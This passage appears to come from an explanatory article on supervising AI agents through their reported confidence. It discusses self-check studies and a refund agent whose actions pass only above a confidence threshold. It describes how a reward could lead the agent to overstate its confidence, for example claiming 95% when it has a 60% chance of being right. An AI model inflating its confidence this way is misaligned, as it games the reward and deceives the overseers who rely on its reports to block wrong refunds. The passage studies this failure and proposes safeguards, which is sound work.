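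Derner suggests two signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answers: how often repeated classifications all agree, and how often people confirm an instruction unchanged after the robot asks about it. Neither has been tested as a warning system. They also can't replace checking outcomes, since an agent can keep reporting the same confidence while its accuracy falls.

Asking the agent to check its own answer gives the supervisor more information, but that information still comes from the agent. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models verify their own answers. On a set of science questions, ranking a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by self-check instead of average token probability cut the error rate among the most confident 80% from 37% to 27%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same change cut the error rate only from 44% to 40%,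 while ranking by the total probability of the answer's tokens cut it to 37.5%. A self-check can make selection worse if the model assigns its highest confidence to wrong answers.

The supervisor's threshold can also give the agent a reason to overstate its confidence. Suppose the company later trains the agent with a reward of 1 for each correct refund that goes through and 0 for everything else. If the agent has a 60% chance of being right and says so, the software holds the refund and the agent earns nothing. If it states 95%, it earns 0.6 on average. To remove this incentive, the company has to penalize wrong refunds according to their real cost or keep the threshold out of the training reward.

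An agent's reported confidence is not independent evidence that its action is right. If the agent has misread the billing log, its decision, confidence and self-check can all be wrong for the same reason. A program that looks up the customer's payments and counts the charges doesn't depend on the agent's reading, so it can catch a wrong refund even when the agent reports 99% confidence.
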